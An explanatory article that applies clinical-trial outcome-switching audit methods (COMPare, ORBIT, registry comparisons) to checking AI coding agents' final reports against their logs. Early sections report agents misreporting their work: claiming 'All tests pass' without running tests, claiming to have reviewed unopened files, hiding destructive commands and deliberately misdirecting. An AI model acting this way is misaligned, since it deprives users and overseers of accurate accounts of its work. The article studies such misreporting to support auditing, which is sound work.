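# Comparing what AI agents report with what they did: audit methods from clinical trials

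## What is compared when a report is audited?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or calling online services. People now give agents jobs that last for hours, and the agent's final report is often all that the user reads. Auditing such a report means comparing it with another record of the same work. Medical researchers have made this kind of comparison for more than two decades, checking published clinical trials against the plans that investigators wrote before the trials began. Their methods offer a model for checking agents.

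*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and includes a hand check of a sample of the agents' claims. One report contained the claim "All tests pass." A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the result, so a developer who reads this will assume that the agent ran the tests and saw them succeed. The relevant part of the session's record contains twelve actions, all either file reads or text searches through the test files. The agent never ran a test, so although the tests may pass, its actions could not have established that.

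The medical case is a trial of sofosbuvir–velpatasvir, a tablet for hepatitis C, which Feld and Zeuzem (2015) published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A clinical trial tests a treatment on patients, usually by randomly assigning them to the treatment, a placebo or a rival treatment. The things it measures in those patients are its outcomes, or end points. The primary outcome is the one the trial is mainly designed to test, and the others are secondary. The investigators had registered two primary outcomes: the share of patients free of detectable virus twelve weeks after treatment, and the share who stopped treatment because of an adverse event, meaning a medical problem that arose while they were taking the tablets. The article lists only the virus result as primary and puts stopping because of an adverse event among the secondary end points.

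Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, found this change when they audited 67 trials from five leading medical journals. The official results entry for the same trial in the EU Clinical Trials Register, *A Phase 3, Multicenter, Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study* (2016), also lists both outcomes as primary. The entry went online almost eleven months after the article, so it cannot prove what the investigators had planned, but it is consistent with the auditors' reading.

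### Three records

In both cases the auditor has, at least in principle, three records to work with.

| Record | Clinical trial | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The plan or request | Protocol or registry entry | User's request |
| The work itself | Trial data | Log |
| The account of the work | Journal article | Agent's report |

A protocol is the full written plan of a trial. A registry is a public database, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where investigators record a trial's main features, including its outcomes, with a date stamp. An outcome recorded in either one before the trial begins is called pre-specified. Investigators cannot have chosen a pre-specified outcome based on the results, because they recorded it before there were any.

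An AI agent works by making tool calls. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a file. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next request. The software saves the calls and results as they happen, and this record is the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the agent does not write it. The report is the agent's own prose, usually its final message, and what the agent writes there does not change the log.

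Many agents also state a plan before they start ("I'll read the config, then run the tests"). That plan is useful evidence, but the user's request corresponds more closely to a protocol, since an agent may drop its own plan for good reasons while the user still expects what they asked for. The work also leaves traces outside the log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' messages with the changes the agents made on disk, which checks the resulting state rather than the steps.

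Auditors of trials and auditors of agents usually compare different pairs of records. Trial auditors rarely have access to everything the investigators measured, so they compare the article with the plan and infer what is missing. An agent's work is normally recorded, and an auditor who can get that record can check the report against it directly. The auditor still needs the request to tell what the agent was supposed to do but didn't.

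### Why an undeclared change matters in a trial

By convention, researchers call a difference between two groups of patients statistically significant if the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large (the p-value) is less than 5%. A trial with a single primary outcome therefore has about a one-in-twenty chance of a false success when the treatment has no effect.

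Suppose the investigators measure *k* outcomes and choose the headline afterwards. If the treatment has no effect and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^*k*. The trials that Goldacre and colleagues audited had on average 1.4 primary and 12.2 secondary pre-specified outcomes, or about 14 in total, and for *k* = 14 the formula gives 51%. Outcomes in a real trial overlap, which usually makes the true figure lower. Still, a reader who sees the chosen outcome labelled as primary will assume that the chance of a false positive was 5%, when it may have been closer to 50%.

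This can happen even when the outcome keeps the same name. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of the same bleeding outcome. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. The same patients could therefore yield strong evidence of an effect or none, depending on what counted as a bleed. The reanalysis did not show that the original investigators had chosen their definition because of the result it gave.

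Investigators often have good reasons to change an outcome, and a reader who knows about the change can allow for it. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted openly declared changes as correct reporting, in line with CONSORT, the standard guideline for writing up trials. The current version, set out in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, also has authors state the registry, the registration number and date, and where readers can find the protocol.

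Outcome switching means publishing outcomes that differ from the pre-specified ones without disclosing the change. Investigators may have dropped an outcome, added one, moved one up or down in rank, or measured it at a different time. Selective reporting is a stronger charge, that someone chose which results to publish based on what they showed. An auditor can detect outcome switching by comparing two documents, but establishing selective reporting also requires knowing something about the results and when the decision was made. Prieto and colleagues warn that a discrepancy alone does not prove bias.

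The hepatitis trial shows why the warning is needed. The investigators switched an outcome, but they had no unfavourable result to hide. The article reports that one of 624 patients on the drug stopped treatment because of an adverse event, compared with two of 116 on placebo, which favours the drug.

### False statements, omissions and intent

An agent's report can mislead by stating something false or by leaving something out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, then checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. Suppose an agent is asked to review 40 files and opens 30. If it reports that it reviewed all 40, the report is false. If it lists the problems it found but doesn't mention the ten unopened files, every sentence may be true, but the report has an undisclosed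 gap. Smyth and colleagues class both reports as misleading. A report that discloses the ten unopened files is not misleading, even if it disappoints the user.

False statements need a further distinction, because a log can fail to support a claim without refuting it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) separates claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records allow. Both are unsupported claims. "All tests pass" goes further than its log, but a failing test run in the log would have contradicted it. Yang and colleagues add that a gap in support does not make a claim false. They also do not fault an agent merely for skipping a test, since an agent that edits a file and reports only the edit has told the truth.

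The quality of the work can therefore differ from the accuracy of the report. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or describe a finished one wrongly.

Omissions are harder to define, since every report leaves things out. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. Users don't want every action listed, but they do need to hear about requested work that the agent did not do and, arguably, any step with serious consequences. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, for example, counts runs in which an agent executes a destructive command and never mentions it.

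Whether the agent meant to deceive is a separate question. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a falsehood as deception only if it serves some end, so a model that invents a plausible citation because it has no access to the real references has made an error. An auditor can seldom tell from a log and a report which of the two happened. Smyth and colleagues therefore define their measure so that it needs no inference about intent, and Goldacre and colleagues did not comment on the motives of the trial investigators whose articles they criticised.

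An agent can deliberately mislead without saying anything false. *Trilemma* (2026) reports an experiment on how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. Among 135 agents that pursued one particular option, 41 made false claims and another 66 misdirected without making a specific false claim. An auditor who looked only for false statements would have missed most of the agents that misled.

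### Errors of other kinds

Language models also make mistakes that this kind of audit is not designed to catch. If an agent writes that a software library was first released in 2012 and the true year is 2014, it has made an error about the world, which an auditor would find by looking up the library. If it writes that it read the library's documentation, an auditor can check the log. Smyth and colleagues use this difference to distinguish overclaiming from hallucination. The evidence against an overclaim is already in the agent's own tool results. Yang and colleagues likewise exclude general explanations of how a tool works, but they include an agent's diagnosis of the fault it was asked to investigate, because that diagnosis is a result of the work.

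An agent's account of its reasoning can also be wrong. The agent may write that it chose a fix for its simplicity when a hint in the user's message had steered it. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful. The log records what the agent did and in what order, but that is rarely enough to establish why.

### The statistics

Large audits often use an automated judge, a language model that decides whether a claim is supported, and researchers then measure how reliable its verdicts are. For example, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took 99 claims that their own judge had already assessed and coded them again by hand, without seeing its verdicts.

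| | Judge: unsupported | Judge: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: unsupported | 26 | 37 |
| Human: supported | 7 | 29 |

Take the human coding as correct, and treat the judge as a detector of unsupported claims.

- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported. The judge flagged 33 and was right about 26, so precision is 26/33, or 0.79.
- Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flagged: 26/63, or 0.41.
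- Specificity is the share of supported claims that the judge correctly left alone: 29/36, or 0.81.
- F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.54. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the F1 for detecting supported claims (0.57), which gives 0.56.
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Judge and human agreed on 55 of 99 claims, or 0.556. Given how often each of them chose each label, chance alone would yield 0.455. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.556 − 0.455)/(1 − 0.455), or 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.
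- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to detectors that give a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. If two unsupported claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and two supported claims score 0.6 and 0.1, the unsupported claim wins in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.

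Precision depends heavily on how common unsupported claims are. In the sample above, 63 of 99 claims were unsupported. If the same judge checked 1,000 claims of which only 100 were unsupported, with the same recall and specificity, it would flag about 41 unsupported claims and about 175 sound ones, and its precision would drop from 0.79 to 0.19.

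## How do auditors decide that a clinical trial misreported its outcomes?

The audit of 67 trials by Goldacre and colleagues is a useful example because the team published its instructions, coding sheets and correspondence with journals. The project, called COMPare, ran at the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford. It covered every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*, so the auditors could not pick out trials that looked suspicious. All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT guideline, which gave the team a published standard to apply.

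### From the plan to the coding sheet

One researcher took charge of each trial and gathered the article, its appendices, the registry entry and the protocol. The researcher first established when the trial had begun, since only outcomes written down before that date count as pre-specified. The next job was to find a reference record, in a fixed order of preference:

1. a protocol from before the start of the trial, or a later version with a change log that revealed the original outcomes;
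2. failing that, the last version of the registry entry from before the start;
3. if neither existed, nothing, in which case the trial had no pre-specified outcomes and the article should have declared all of its outcomes as new.

Investigators can edit a registry entry after they have seen their results, so a match between the current entry and the article doesn't show that the outcomes were reported as planned. Registries approved by the World Health Organization must keep a history of changes, as Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) note in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*. COMPare's coders used that history to recover the earlier version of an entry. They often needed to, because only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial started.

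The researcher listed every pre-specified outcome on a sheet, then read the full article and its appendices, noting whether each outcome appeared and whether it was still primary or secondary as planned. The researcher also listed outcomes that appeared in the article but not in the plan, unless the authors had flagged them as new. Outcomes counted as the same if they had the same meaning, even if the article and the plan worded them differently.

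A second researcher then checked the sheet, and one of three senior academics repeated the whole extraction in a meeting with the team. Before calling an outcome unreported, they searched the text for key terms and went through all the results tables. If they couldn't agree, they brought in another of the senior academics. Each trial took one to seven hours.

The team posted its coding sheets online while the project was still running, and the authors and editors it had criticised had a strong reason to look for mistakes. The feedback revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies (0.26%). In both cases, the coders had overlooked an outcome that the article reported in its running text under a very different name from the one in the plan.

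That percentage is best read as a minimum, because it counts only mistakes that somebody noticed and the team accepted. Critics had little reason to point out discrepancies that the coders had missed. The team itself found more misreporting in one trial after the journal's deadline for letters had passed. A proper estimate would need a separate team to code the same trials from scratch.

### Why a declared change counts as correct

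COMPare accepted openly declared changes. This rule allows for cases where investigators learn from other trials that they chose the wrong time point, or recruit fewer patients than they expected. It also covers postponed results. According to COMPare's *FAQ*, the coders removed outcomes from the total if the article said they would appear in a later publication.

Under this rule, the coders only had to check whether the article disclosed the change. They did not have to decide whether the new outcome was better than the old one, or whether the investigators had already seen which one favoured the treatment. Outsiders can rarely settle such questions, and trying to do so would have turned the team's letters to journals into arguments about medicine or accusations of bad faith.

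However, an article can get full marks from COMPare even if the change it declares was unsound. The EQUATOR Network's *10. Changes to trial protocol*, part of the guidance on CONSORT, treats a change based on unblinded data, which reveal who received which treatment, as much more problematic than other changes. COMPare's score doesn't distinguish between them because it measures disclosure, so readers still have to judge whether the change was sound.

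### Classifying a discrepancy

Jones and colleagues sort discrepancies in primary outcomes into five categories, adapted from earlier work by Chan and colleagues:

- omitted: a planned primary outcome does not appear in the article;
- added: the article has a primary outcome that the plan does not contain;
- demoted: a planned primary outcome appears as secondary;
- promoted: a planned secondary outcome appears as primary;
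- retimed: the outcome appears, but at a different time point.

The change in the hepatitis C trial described earlier was a demotion. COMPare also looked for omitted, added and retimed secondary outcomes.

To use these categories, an auditor must tell whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. Prieto and colleagues list further discrepancies in which the name stays the same but the definition, the instrument or the calculation changes. In 2011, Zarin and colleagues proposed a framework that breaks an outcome into five elements, which *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* adopts. The domain is the general concept, such as depression. The measurement is the instrument, such as a particular questionnaire. The metric is what the investigators take from each patient, such as the score at one visit or the change since the start. The aggregation is how they summarise a group, such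 as by the mean or the percentage of patients above a threshold. The fifth element is the time point.

A change in any of these elements can change the result. Rank is not one of them because it describes an outcome's role, not how investigators arrive at its value, as Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*. Promoting or demoting an outcome therefore doesn't change the outcome or its result.

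Registry entries often leave elements out. Ying and colleagues give the example of an entry that names only the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, and weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12. Each of the three follow-up visits can be analysed as a score or as a change from the start, and summarised as a mean or as a percentage past a threshold, which allows at least 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 results. Ying and colleagues put the maximum at 27, and an investigator could pick any of these results and still match the entry.

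They also propose a six-element version, which replaces aggregation with two elements: whether each patient's value is a number or a category, and any cut-off used to obtain it. They developed the guidance by having pairs of raters define 3,424 outcomes from 225 registered trials and revised it whenever an outcome did not fit.

#### A worked example

REEACT was a British trial of two computer programs that deliver therapy for depression. COMPare's letter about it, and the exchange that followed, appear among the responses to the BMJ's *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*. Set out by element, the primary outcome looks like this:

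| Element | Registry entry | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Depression | Depression |
| Measurement | PHQ-9 and an "ICD-10 depression score" | PHQ-9 |
| Metric | Not explicit | Status at one time point |
| Aggregation | Not stated | Patients classed as depressed or not |
| Time point | Four months | Four months |

COMPare's coders recorded the ICD-10 score as omitted, although they could not work out what it was. The only mention they could find online was the trial's registry entry. Among the secondary outcomes, they recorded the EQ-5D, a quality-of-life questionnaire, as omitted. They also recorded the yes-or-no version of the PHQ-9, at three time points, as added. They reported no outcomes as demoted, promoted or retimed.

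The table clearly shows the omission of the ICD-10 score, but whether the yes-or-no outcome departed from the entry is more debatable. The entry referred to depression "severity", which suggests a score, but did not specify how the investigators would summarise the PHQ-9, so reporting the percentage of patients above a threshold was arguably consistent with it.

When a registry entry is vague, coders have to guess what the investigators meant. Goldacre (2016), in *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, discusses a trial whose registered primary outcome was "glycaemic control", which names a domain but no specific measure. The coders took it to mean HbA1c, a standard blood test for long-term glucose levels, which the trial's article reported as a secondary outcome. The journal's editors replied that the investigators had defined the term differently. The article's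 primary outcomes were fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance. Both gave statistically significant results, while HbA1c did not. HbA1c is the more natural reading, but the entry did not rule out the others, so a reader can't tell whether the investigators chose their definition before or after seeing the results.

### Is each time point a separate outcome?

COMPare counted a measure taken at three time points as three outcomes. *Lessons in Outcome Switching* (Dale, 2016) shows this in ERASE, a trial of treatments for leg pain caused by narrowed arteries. The protocol dates from 2009, before the trial began in May 2010. Its primary outcome was how far patients could walk after one, six and twelve months, which counted as three primary outcomes. The protocol also contained 37 secondary outcomes, after the coders removed one on costs that the authors had openly deferred to another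 publication. The article reported all three primary outcomes and 21 of the secondary ones, omitted the other 16, and added six that were not in the protocol.

The investigators in another trial objected that counting each visit separately exaggerated outcome switching. They had reported symptoms of depression and anxiety at several visits over two years, and COMPare had recorded 21 undeclared additional outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues replied that the article's results table gave a separate mean for each visit, and that the investigators had specified none of those time points before the trial.

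Auditors keep time points separate because a treatment may work at three months and not at twelve, and investigators who are free to choose which visit to report can choose the one with the best result. Time points can also look alike but measure different things. The hepatitis C investigators had planned to report how many patients were free of detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. When COMPare recorded this outcome as missing, the *New England Journal of Medicine* pointed to a figure for week four. That figure came from the fourth week of treatment, so it could not show whether the virus stayed undetectable after patients stopped taking the tablets.

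Ying and colleagues offer a workable rule. Visits count as separate outcomes if investigators analyse them separately, and as one outcome if they all feed into a single estimate, such as a rate of decline. By that rule, COMPare was right to separate the visits in ERASE.

The objection is stronger against totals, because dropping one questionnaire can produce three discrepancies. If the three adverse-event outcomes in ERASE count as one measure, the 16 missing secondary outcomes come from only six measures. The share reported barely changes, from 57% (21 of 37) when each time point is counted separately to 54% (7 of 13) when each measure is counted once.

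COMPare did not always count outcomes consistently either. In its letter about REEACT, it counted the EQ-5D as one missing outcome out of four, although the plan listed it at three time points, but it counted the yes-or-no PHQ-9 as three added outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues later described the same trial as missing three secondary outcomes out of eleven. The share of trials with at least one discrepancy depends less on such choices than the number of discrepancies does, so it is safer to compare between audits.

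### Can a protocol overrule the registry?

REEACT investigator Simon Gilbody and three colleagues defended their article in *REEACT is entirely consistent with CONSORT and the authors exceeded reporting requirements*, a reply that the *BMJ* posted in December 2015. They wrote that the trial's protocol had been public for years and specified the yes-or-no outcome. COMPare answered that the version they cited dated from December 2012, three years after data collection began.

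According to the BMJ's correction of January 2016, the investigators had reduced the primary outcome to the PHQ-9 alone before the trial started. If so, the registry entry was out of date, no result could have influenced the decision, and anyone who inferred that the investigators had hidden a disappointing ICD-10 result would have been wrong. COMPare was still right that there was an undisclosed difference between the article and the registered plan. The correction gives no date for the decision to use a yes-or-no outcome, so it does not settle that part of the dispute.

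The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that a trial's protocol is a better guide to what the investigators intended than its registry entry, because registry entries are only extracts and are often vague or out of date. They cited a neck pain trial whose registry entry listed assessments at three, six and twelve months. The protocol named twelve months as the primary time point, but COMPare had marked the article's use of twelve months as incorrect.

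Goldacre replied that the neck-pain protocol was published more than a year after the trial began, so it could not show what the investigators had planned beforehand. Readers also cannot check an unpublished protocol. None of the five *Annals* trials in the audit had a public protocol from before the trial began.

Pre-specification no longer limits investigators' choice of outcomes if they can keep two different plans and decide later which one counts. For one trial, COMPare found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. COMPare did accept later protocols that had a change log, because a late document can be good evidence of an early decision if it records when each change took place.

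COMPare and some investigators also disagreed about when a trial's outcomes must be fixed. The investigators in PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, argued that they had fixed theirs before anyone unblinded the data. This is a strong statistical defence, since people who do not know which group did better cannot easily choose an outcome that favours the treatment. COMPare kept the start of the trial as its deadline because CONSORT asks authors to declare any change after that point. Outsiders can also verify the start date much more easily than they can verify when investigators first saw their results.

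According to current guidance in the EQUATOR Network's *14. Outcomes*, the outcomes in an article should agree with both the protocol and the registry. If the two conflict, the authors should say so, whichever one they followed, which largely removes the need to rank the two documents.

### When there is no plan to check

Many trials have no available plan. *Selective outcome reporting in randomised controlled trials including participants with stroke*, a systematic review, found no registry entry or protocol for 462 trials, 77% of its random sample. Reviewers can still look for signs that investigators measured something and left it out. The ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials) classification helps them do this using the article itself and knowledge of what doctors usually measure. It is intended for systematic reviewers, who combine the results of many trials and need to know whether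 a result is missing because it was disappointing.

Kirkham, Altman and colleagues (2018), in *Outcome reporting bias in trials*, describe the procedure. Reviewers draw up a grid with a row for each trial and a column for each outcome. Where a result is missing or incomplete, they assign a letter:

| Class | What the reviewers conclude | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | Analysed; article states only that the result was not significant | High |
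| B | Analysed; article states only that the result was significant | None |
| C | Analysed; too little detail to combine with other trials | Low |
| D | Analysed; no result given | High |
| E | Measured; probably analysed and left out because not significant | High |
| F | Measured; probably not analysed | Low |
| G | Not mentioned; probably measured, analysed and left out because not significant | High |
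| H | Not mentioned; probably not measured | Low |
| I | Clearly not measured | None |

These classes apply to a treatment's benefits, and a separate set covers harms. Classes A to D are based on statements in the article, but E to H require judgement, so at least two people should classify each trial independently. Related outcomes provide some of the best clues. If an epilepsy trial reports how many patients had their seizures halved, the investigators must have counted seizures, and could also have reported how many patients had none.

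In *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2010) checked such judgements against what investigators told them. They contacted the investigators of ten trials of magnesium for acute asthma that had not reported lung function, hospital admission or both, and nine replied. Lung function was missing from four trials, and the replies confirmed the reviewers' classification in all three that could be checked. Hospital admission was missing from eight, and the replies confirmed only one classification. In three of those eight trials every patient was in hospital anyway, and in two others the investigators had not measured admission. Dwan and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to hospital admission being harder to define.

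Kirkham and colleagues report that ORBIT has high sensitivity, or recall, which does not count false alarms. The asthma example has too few classifications, only twelve, to give a general error rate, but it suggests treating an E or a G as a reason to write to the investigators, not as proof that they withheld a result. Auditors still need judgement when they have a trial's plan. The stroke reviewers disagreed most often about modified outcomes, such as those with changed time points, because they could see a discrepancy but often lacked the evidence to decide whether it put the trial at risk of bias.

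### Audits that can see the missing results

Comparing a trial's registry entry with its article can show that investigators dropped an outcome, but not what they found when they measured it. This makes it hard to tell whom the change favoured. Jones and colleagues note that auditors could not tell this for as many as half of the trials they examined.

Some auditors have been able to compare a trial's published article with unpublished results. Drug companies give regulators detailed results when they apply for approval, and lawsuits sometimes make internal company documents public. An auditor can use these sources to look up the result for an omitted outcome and see whether the article left out a failure. Kirkham and colleagues quote a 2009 study by Vedula and colleagues, who compared internal documents about the drug gabapentin with the published articles. When the internal documents showed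 no significant effect on the protocol's primary outcome, the trial was either not reported in full or reported with a different primary outcome. A registry audit could have found the changed outcomes but could not have linked them to the failed results.

Auditors can check a trial's analyses in the same way. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (Dwan, Altman and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that compared journal articles with other trial documents. The review covered how investigators analysed their data as well as what they measured.

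Auditors can get internal documents for only some drugs and some trials, often because of a dispute, and what they find in them may not be typical of trials in general. Anyone can consult a registry, so a small team can audit every trial that a journal publishes.

Checking an agent's report against its log is closer to this second kind of audit. A log is also better evidence than most company documents in one respect, because the agent does not write it, while the company's internal reports were written by people with an interest in the trial.

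## How often are trial outcomes misreported, and in whose favour?

In about a third of published trials, a primary outcome differs from the one the investigators registered. Large reviews have found similar averages, but single audits have found anything from no discrepancies to discrepancies in nearly every trial. The share rises steeply when auditors also count secondary outcomes. Auditors have more difficulty establishing whether the changes favour particular results, because they often can't see the results that an article left out.

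### Primary outcomes

Jones and colleagues collected 27 audits that compared registry entries with articles. The median audit covered 65 trials and found a primary-outcome discrepancy in 31% of them. The middle half of the audits found rates between 17% and 45%.

Part of this spread comes from the choice of reference record. Six audits had figures for outcomes registered before the trial enrolled patients, and their median was 41%. Another 18 used the registry entry as it stood when the auditors looked it up, and their median was 26%. Jones and colleagues infer that investigators often edit their entries afterwards to match the article. They consider 41% the more informative figure for outcome switching.

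A larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023), pooled 70 audits of primary outcomes, covering 6,314 studies, almost all of them medical. The 95% confidence interval for the average share of studies with a discrepancy was 29% to 37%. The 95% prediction interval, where the result of one more audit would probably fall, was 10% to 68%. The average is estimated fairly precisely, but audit results vary so much that it is a poor guide to any particular set of trials.

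The TARG group could not clearly explain why the audits differed so much, though it tested factors including the research field, the type of plan, the version of the registry entry and the year of publication. In one analysis, auditors who used the latest registry entry found fewer discrepancies, as Jones and colleagues would predict, but chance could explain that result. The group also found no sign that later audits report lower rates.

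Most audits cover a single specialty or a handful of journals. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead drew a random 5% of the trial reports it retrieved for 2011 to 2015, whatever the disease or journal. Three more recent audits have narrower samples. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) examined drug trials from the first 17 months of the pandemic. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) took trials from 12 journals on digestive and liver disease. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (Pool, Ruiz del Portal Luyten and colleagues, 2024) started with malaria trials in a registry and looked for the articles reporting them.

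| Audit | Sample | Primary-outcome discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | All fields, published 2011–2015 | 130 of 389 trials (33%) |
| Kapp and colleagues | COVID-19 drugs, published to May 2021 | 104 of 212 trials (49%) |
| Shang and colleagues | Digestive and liver disease, published 2017–2021 | 76 of 285 trials (27%) |
| Pool and colleagues | Malaria, registered 2010–2020 | 222 of 466 publications (48%) |

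The two highest figures, for COVID-19 and malaria, may overstate misreporting. Doctors' understanding of COVID-19 changed quickly in 2020, so investigators often had good reasons to revise a trial. Even so, 39 of the 104 trials replaced their primary outcomes completely, while 21 changed only the time frame or the way of expressing the result. The malaria figure counts publications instead of trials. One registered trial can produce several articles, and an article that covers only part of the trial may look discrepant for that reason alone.

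The most common type of change also differs between audits. In about half of the discrepant trials that Chen and colleagues found, the article omitted a registered primary outcome or did not label it as primary, and only 13% involved a different time point. Among the trials that Shang and colleagues examined, a different time point was the most common discrepancy, at 42%. Some of this difference may be real, but auditors also differ in how strictly they read vague registry entries.

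### Counting trials or counting outcomes

Goldacre and colleagues found at least one undeclared discrepancy in 58 of the 67 trials in the COMPare audit (87%). The same articles correctly reported 74 of the 97 pre-specified primary outcomes (76%). Both figures can be right because a trial counted as discrepant if even one outcome was missing or had been added without disclosure, and most of the problems lay outside the primary outcomes.

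The articles correctly reported 450 of 818 pre-specified secondary outcomes (55%). They also contained 365 additional outcomes not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The audit's 756 discrepancies therefore consist of 23 planned primary outcomes (3%) and 368 planned secondary outcomes that were not correctly reported, plus the 365 undeclared additions.

The share of trials with at least one misreported outcome can be much higher than the share of outcomes misreported, because each trial has many outcomes. Suppose that each of 14 planned outcomes had a 10% chance of going missing, independently of the others. The share of trials missing at least one would be 1 − 0.9^14, or 77%, even though 90% of outcomes would be reported on average. In practice, omissions tend to cluster within trials, which would lower the 77%, but the gap can still be large.

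The choice of measure also changes which journal looks best.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Undeclared additions per trial | Trials with any discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 100% |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 67% |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 85% |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 83% |
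| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 91% |

Articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, the best result of the five journals, but 20 of the journal's 22 trials had a discrepancy. The *BMJ* ranked last on primary outcomes and first on secondary ones. Its sample had only three trials and four primary outcomes, so one article could have moved it a long way up or down either ranking. The audit is good evidence that all five journals published misreported outcomes, but it doesn't give a reliable ranking of them.

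Other researchers have also found more discrepancies in secondary outcomes than in primary ones. Based on 22 audits, the TARG group estimated that an average of between 50% and 75% of studies had a secondary-outcome discrepancy. In their malaria audit, Pool and colleagues found such discrepancies in 341 of 466 publications (73%). Some omissions are unsurprising, because investigators usually plan far more secondary outcomes than primary ones and journals limit article length, but readers still need to know that the missing outcomes existed.

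Two other audits also found reporting problems in a larger share of studies than of outcomes. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of stroke trials that found selective reporting in 72 of 82 trials (88%) but in 497 of 819 outcomes (61%). Nguyen, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias*, examined interrupted time series studies, in which researchers track a measure before and after a change, such as a new prescribing policy, without assigning anyone at random. They found discrepancies in 31 of 42 studies (74%) and in 202 of 388 outcomes (52%).

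### How often authors declare a change

COMPare counted declared changes as correct, but many other auditors did not separate them from undeclared ones. For 57 of the 89 audits in its full review, the TARG group could not tell how many studies had declared their discrepancies. The headline rates therefore include some changes that readers were told about.

Excluding declared changes would not lower the rates much, because the audits that checked for declarations found few. The TARG group estimated that between 4% and 19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one. Kapp and colleagues found that 16 of the 104 COVID-19 trials that had switched a primary outcome disclosed the switch, and excluding those 16 reduces the rate from 49% to 42%. Shang and colleagues found no explanation in any of their 76 discrepant trials. In COMPare, authors declared 13.7% of the outcomes they had added.

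Nguyen and colleagues found a somewhat better record in interrupted time series studies, where authors justified 56 of 202 discrepancies (28%). Their reasons were mostly practical, most commonly that an event had been too rare to analyse. Such explanations take only a sentence, so it is harder to excuse leaving them out elsewhere for lack of space.

Peer review did not correct outcome switching in the COVID-19 trials. Of these trials, 78 appeared first as preprints, which are manuscripts made public before peer review, and later in journals. Kapp and colleagues could compare the primary outcomes in 69 of these pairs. Outcome switching was the same in the journal version as in the preprint, and only one journal article added a justification for it.

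### Do the changes favour significant results?

The strongest test uses trials where researchers know the results that the article left out or reported only in part. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, reviewed studies that followed trials from their original protocols to publication. Statistically significant outcomes had higher odds of being fully reported than nonsignificant ones, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 4.7. Broadly, an outcome is fully reported if the article gives enough detail for another researcher to combine the result with those of other trials.

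An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. If authors fully reported half of their non-significant outcomes, the odds of full reporting for those outcomes would be 1 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.4, the odds for significant outcomes would be 2.4 to 1, so 71% would be fully reported. That makes them about 1.4 times as likely to be fully reported, not 2.4 times. With an odds ratio of 4.7, the share would be 82%.

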